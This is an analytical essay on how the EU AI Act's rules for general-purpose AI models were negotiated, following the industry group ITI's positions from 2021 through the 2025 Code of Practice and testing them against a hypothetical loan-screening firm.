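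The request on Annex I was based on the earlier complaint about overlap. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as medical devices and toys, while the Commission adds AI requirements to each sector's own rules for products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) argued that moving the laws from Section A to Section B would avoid a separate AI assessment of the same product. The Commission objected that this would weaken a law designed to apply across sectors and lead to inconsistent standards. Testing companies feared that expertise in assessing AI would become fragmented.

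DIGITALEUROPE overlooks that Article 43 already combined the two assessments into one procedure. But manufacturers still had to meet two sets of requirements, and the extra paperwork could be considerable for a machine with a small AI component.

The request on registration concerned providers who use the exemption in Article 6(3) because they consider a listed system harmless. The AI Act still requires them to enter the system in the EU database and briefly explain why the exemption applies. ITI and the other signatories wanted to return to the Commission's proposal to drop this duty, arguing that this would reduce "disproportionate burdens" on companies and authorities while preserving the risk-based approach.

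The legislators had the stronger case for keeping the registration duty. Providers have an interest in deciding that their systems qualify for the exemption. Without the register, authorities would often not know which companies had decided this, and could hardly ask for their reasons. The entry is also short compared with the documentation that exempt providers avoid.

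## 2023: the negotiations over foundation models

The 2021 proposal based most of its duties on a system's intended purpose. A foundation model has no single purpose, because it is trained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. The same model can write a birthday poem, summarise a contract or help a bank decide who gets a loan.

A model is also only one part of a finished product. In a brief to Canada's parliament, ITI (2023) described ChatGPT as a system made up of an underlying model, a user interface and other features.

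The Commission wrote its proposal mostly with narrower models in mind, such as those that classify images, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an article written just after the political deal of December 2023. It expected a company that built a high-risk system to get the necessary information from its suppliers. A recital said that suppliers of pre-trained models should cooperate "as appropriate", but the proposal went no further.

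### General-purpose tools in ITI's 2021 papers

ITI may not have raised this problem in the submission, but it had by 4 October 2021, when it signed the *Joint Letter on the European Commission's Proposal for an AI Act*. The signatories worried about companies that offer open-source models or general-purpose APIs, which let a customer's software use a model. In their example, the police later use an open tool for detecting deepfakes, and the tool's provider might then have high-risk duties without the knowledge or means to fulfil them.

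In its 2021 feedback, ITI also complained that the proposal left monitoring after sale almost entirely to providers, although a provider might need its customers' help to deal with a risk. ITI was therefore already concerned about how to divide duties between developers and their customers more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

### The Council's and Parliament's texts

The Council's draft of November 2021 left general-purpose systems outside the law unless someone sold or used one for a purpose the law covered. Kohn and van Neerven (2023) recount in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* that later drafts were stricter.

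The Council of the EU adopted its position on 6 December 2022. Its new Article 4b would apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk ways. According to the Council's press release, the requirements would apply only after the Commission had consulted, assessed the impact and adopted an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation, to adapt them to such systems. Providers could avoid these duties by excluding high-risk uses in their terms.

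OpenAI had released ChatGPT only days earlier, and it had more than 100 million users by January. Parliament was working more slowly and had time to respond. It adopted its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Its Article 28b, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, covered every foundation model, whatever people used it for and even if the developer gave it away under an open-source licence. The provider had to:

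- identify and reduce foreseeable risks, not only to people's health, safety and rights but also to the environment and democracy, and document those that remained
- check the sources of its training data for suitability and bias
- test the model's performance, predictability and security, with the help of independent experts
- write documentation and instructions that let customers meet their own obligations
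- set up a quality management system and register the model in the EU database

Providers of models that generate text, images, audio or video also had to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

Parliament also wanted to help the companies that build on these models. If a company integrated a foundation model directly into a high-risk system, the model's provider had to supply documentation and any technical access or other assistance needed for compliance. Another article made unfair contract terms unenforceable if a supplier imposed them on a small company.

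### The dispute of autumn 2023

At a trilogue on 24 October, the negotiators moved towards a tiered plan, with some rules for all foundation models and stricter rules for the most capable ones. Kohn and van Neerven noted that the stricter tier would mainly affect leading providers, most of them from outside Europe.

The talks broke down on 9 November, when France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Kohn and van Neerven attributed the three governments' change of position to pressure from national AI companies. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha feared the rules would disadvantage them against American and Chinese competitors.

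Germany, France and Italy set out their alternative in a joint paper, reported in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). They supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards describing how a model works, what it can do and where its limits are, and there would be no sanctions at first. An official in Parliament told Euractiv (2023) that this was "a declaration of war".

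On 19 November the Commission proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but softened the duties. It also replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", the term that the AI Act now uses. Nine days later, the Spanish presidency of the Council of the EU sent national governments a further version in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It put a model in the stricter tier if the model had "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matched or exceeded the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations would be presumed to have such capabilities. A model could also qualify through its reach, and would be presumed to do so if it had 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

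### The joint statement of 27 November

On 29 September, ITI had already signed the *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023) with 14 other associations. They wanted the law to focus on foundation models only where companies used them for high-risk purposes. They also wanted developers to be allowed to forbid such uses, or to limit their liability for what others did with a model.

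ITI and five other technology associations made four main points in a more detailed joint statement on 27 November 2023, when the compromise was under discussion.

The signatories said that the AI Act was meant to regulate risky uses, "not the types of technology being used". In their view, rules for foundation models broke with that approach. France, Germany and Italy had made a similar argument a week earlier, though partly to protect competitors of ITI's largest members.

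They objected to classifying models as "highly capable" or "high impact" by criteria not clearly linked to the risk of the systems built with those models. They said that any technical measure should reflect the scientific consensus, and that the EU should consult industry, academics and civil society before choosing one.

They asked for a formal mechanism for model providers to give deployers relevant and necessary information, including on a model's capabilities and limitations. This would help companies further down the chain comply with the high-risk rules.

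**Copyright.** They opposed new duties on copyrighted training data. Article 4 of the EU's Copyright Directive already lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder opts out. They added that nobody had assessed the impact of the new duties or consulted stakeholders on them.

The third point is in tension with the first. If developers cannot see what their customers build, as ITI had argued since 2021, a reliable duty to share information has to cover the model in general. Such a duty is itself a rule about a type of technology, though a much lighter one than Article 28b.

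ITI's president, Jason Oxman (2023), had given American senators similar advice on 1 November in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He wanted Congress to regulate high-impact uses, "not entire classes of AI technology systems", and repeated ITI's advice to start with existing law. On copyright in training data, he pointed to the Copyright Act.

But Oxman was more explicit about what developers could do. They choose the training data and decide how to test the model, so they are "best positioned to manage model-level risks". Deployers are best placed to assess the risks of a particular use, if developers give them the information they need. ITI thus accepted that some risks arise in the model itself, but ITI and its critics disagreed about whether the law should oblige developers to manage those risks.

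### The case for duties on developers

Six researchers, including Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation, put the opposing case in a policy brief published by the AI Now Institute. They argued that general-purpose AI carries serious risks, that the AI Act must not exempt it, and that it should be defined broadly to cover more than chatbots. More than 50 organisations and individuals signed the brief. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, also wanted binding duties for developers.

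One argument for such duties is that a company that buys a model cannot fix all of its flaws. The company usually cannot see the training data, and training a replacement would cost far more than most products could earn. If 200 companies build on the same flawed model, each has to find and work around the flaw, while the developer could correct it once.

The other argument is about harm that does not pass through a business customer. OpenAI's own safety report on GPT-4 discussed disinformation, cyberattacks and the spread of weapons. A person who misuses a chatbot for these purposes will not carry out a conformity assessment. Rules for hiring tools and credit scoring do not cover such misuse, and only the developer can build in safeguards against it.

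ITI's principle of regulating uses does not adequately address the second argument, since criminal law punishes misuse only after it has happened. The first argument is harder to judge in the abstract, because customers can do a great deal to make a system safer.

### A firm that screens loan applicants

Suppose a small firm pays for access to a large language model and adapts it with 20,000 old loan files. Its product reads a loan application, including the applicant's letter about why they need the money, and recommends whether a bank should lend. Annex III lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. The firm sells the product under its own name, so it is the system's provider and the bank is the deployer.

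The firm tests the product on applicants with similar incomes and repayment records. The product recommends approval for 70% of those with common local names but only 58% of those with foreign-sounding names. When the firm removes the names, the gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to 4. The remaining gap may come from how applicants write their letters, which the model associates with reliability for reasons the firm cannot trace.

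This supports ITI's position on the most important checks. Only the firm has the loan files, knows the product's purpose and can compare its recommendations with actual repayments. The developer could not have found the 12-point gap through general testing of the model. The firm could also reduce the remaining gap by not giving the model the letters, or decide that a language model is the wrong tool for lending.

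But the firm still needs the developer to tell it whether anyone tested the model for bias against people who write in a second language, and what the results were. It also needs to know when the developer changes the model, because a new version could bring the gap back. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get this information by contract.

The texts under negotiation would have given the firm very different amounts of help:

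| Text | What the model's developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| 2021 proposal | cooperate "as appropriate", according to a recital |
| Council, December 2022 | meet adapted high-risk requirements, unless it excluded high-risk uses |
| Parliament, June 2023 | reduce risks, check data for bias, and provide documentation and technical help |
| France, Germany and Italy | publish a model card under a code of conduct, without sanctions at first |
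| AI Act | provide documentation on the model's capabilities and limits |

ITI's September request to let developers forbid high-risk uses would not have helped the firm either. If the developer prohibited credit scoring, the firm would have to find another model or break the contract. A ban makes sense if a model is unsuitable for lending, but a developer could also impose a ban simply to avoid the duties, while customers kept using the model.

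The case for a duty to inform is therefore strong, and ITI supported one. The example is weaker support for Parliament's requirement that every developer reduce risks in areas ranging from health to democracy, because even a careful developer could not have predicted every way a loan product might fail.

### What the AI Act requires

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. The rules are in Articles 51 to 56 of the AI Act. Under Article 53, providers of all general-purpose AI models must:

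- keep technical documentation, including on training and testing, for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand it and comply with the law
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs from text and data mining
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a systemic risk. The loan firm counts as a "downstream provider". The Spanish presidency had left this term undefined on 28 November, but the *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023) of 6 December defined it as the provider of an AI system who integrates a general-purpose model.

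Models with systemic risk form the stricter tier. Under Article 55, their providers must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Spanish draft. The number of business users is now only one of the factors the Commission may consider when it designates other models.

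A developer can estimate the total number of operations by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the training time. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

The Act therefore rejected ITI's first point, since the duties in Article 53 apply however a model is used. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* argues that this did not abandon the risk-based approach, because systemic risks are by nature not confined to one use. That argument is convincing for the stricter tier but less so for the basic duties, which apply to all general-purpose models regardless of risk, although they mostly concern information.

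ITI's objection to the labels was better founded than its objection to regulating models at all. The label "high-impact capabilities" compares a model with the most advanced models and does not describe any harm. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of capability, because small models trained on better data can outperform larger ones. A model well below the computing threshold could treat loan applicants as unfairly as one above it.

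The legislators partly addressed this problem by letting a provider argue that its model does not pose systemic risks despite exceeding the threshold, and by letting the Commission change the threshold or designate a smaller model. A numerical threshold is also practical, because a developer can work out before training whether its model will probably exceed it. The threshold does not measure risk, but it is defensible as a first filter for deciding which models to examine.

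ITI got what it wanted on information-sharing. Article 53 also protects trade secrets, in which the industry had an interest. ITI lost on copyright, where the final duty is in one respect wider than the one Parliament proposed. The Act requires developers to summarise their training content in general, not only the copyrighted part, which spares them from working out which works are protected. ITI was right that the copyright duties were introduced without an impact assessment, but rightsholders will find it difficult to enforce the existing opt-out if they cannot find out what a developer used.

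The duties for new models have applied since August 2025, so the developer of a new model must already give the firm documentation. But the Digital Omnibus on AI has postponed the firm's own duties for high-risk AI systems.

### The Code of Practice

The November 2023 signatories had also asked for "a co-regulatory process" in which companies and experts would help shape the rules. Article 56 provides for something close to this. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for general-purpose models, supervised the drafting. The Code is voluntary, but following it gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

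In August 2024, ITI signed the *Joint Industry Request To Extend Deadline For Trustworthy General Purpose AI Consultation* (2024), which asked the AI Office for more time to reply to its first consultation.

In May 2025, when the drafting was almost finished, ITI and nine other associations issued *Putting Simplification into Action*. They said that the Code could create legal certainty where standards were missing, but that the latest draft was too complex and went beyond the AI Act. They objected to mandatory outside involvement in risk assessments, complicated reporting requirements and some of the copyright measures. They also said the effect on downstream providers was unclear.

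The complaint about outside assessors is similar to ITI's 2021 preference for self-assessment. Article 55 does not expressly require an external evaluator, so the signatories had a reasonable legal argument. Their case was weaker on the merits, because a developer that tests its own model has an interest in finding it safe, and a mistake about the most capable models could affect people far beyond its customers.

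The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It still calls for independent external evaluation, but allows exceptions, for instance if the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The transparency chapter includes a standard documentation form that marks which information should go to downstream providers, such as the loan firm.

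Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, while Meta refused, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. ITI had made the same two criticisms of the draft in May.
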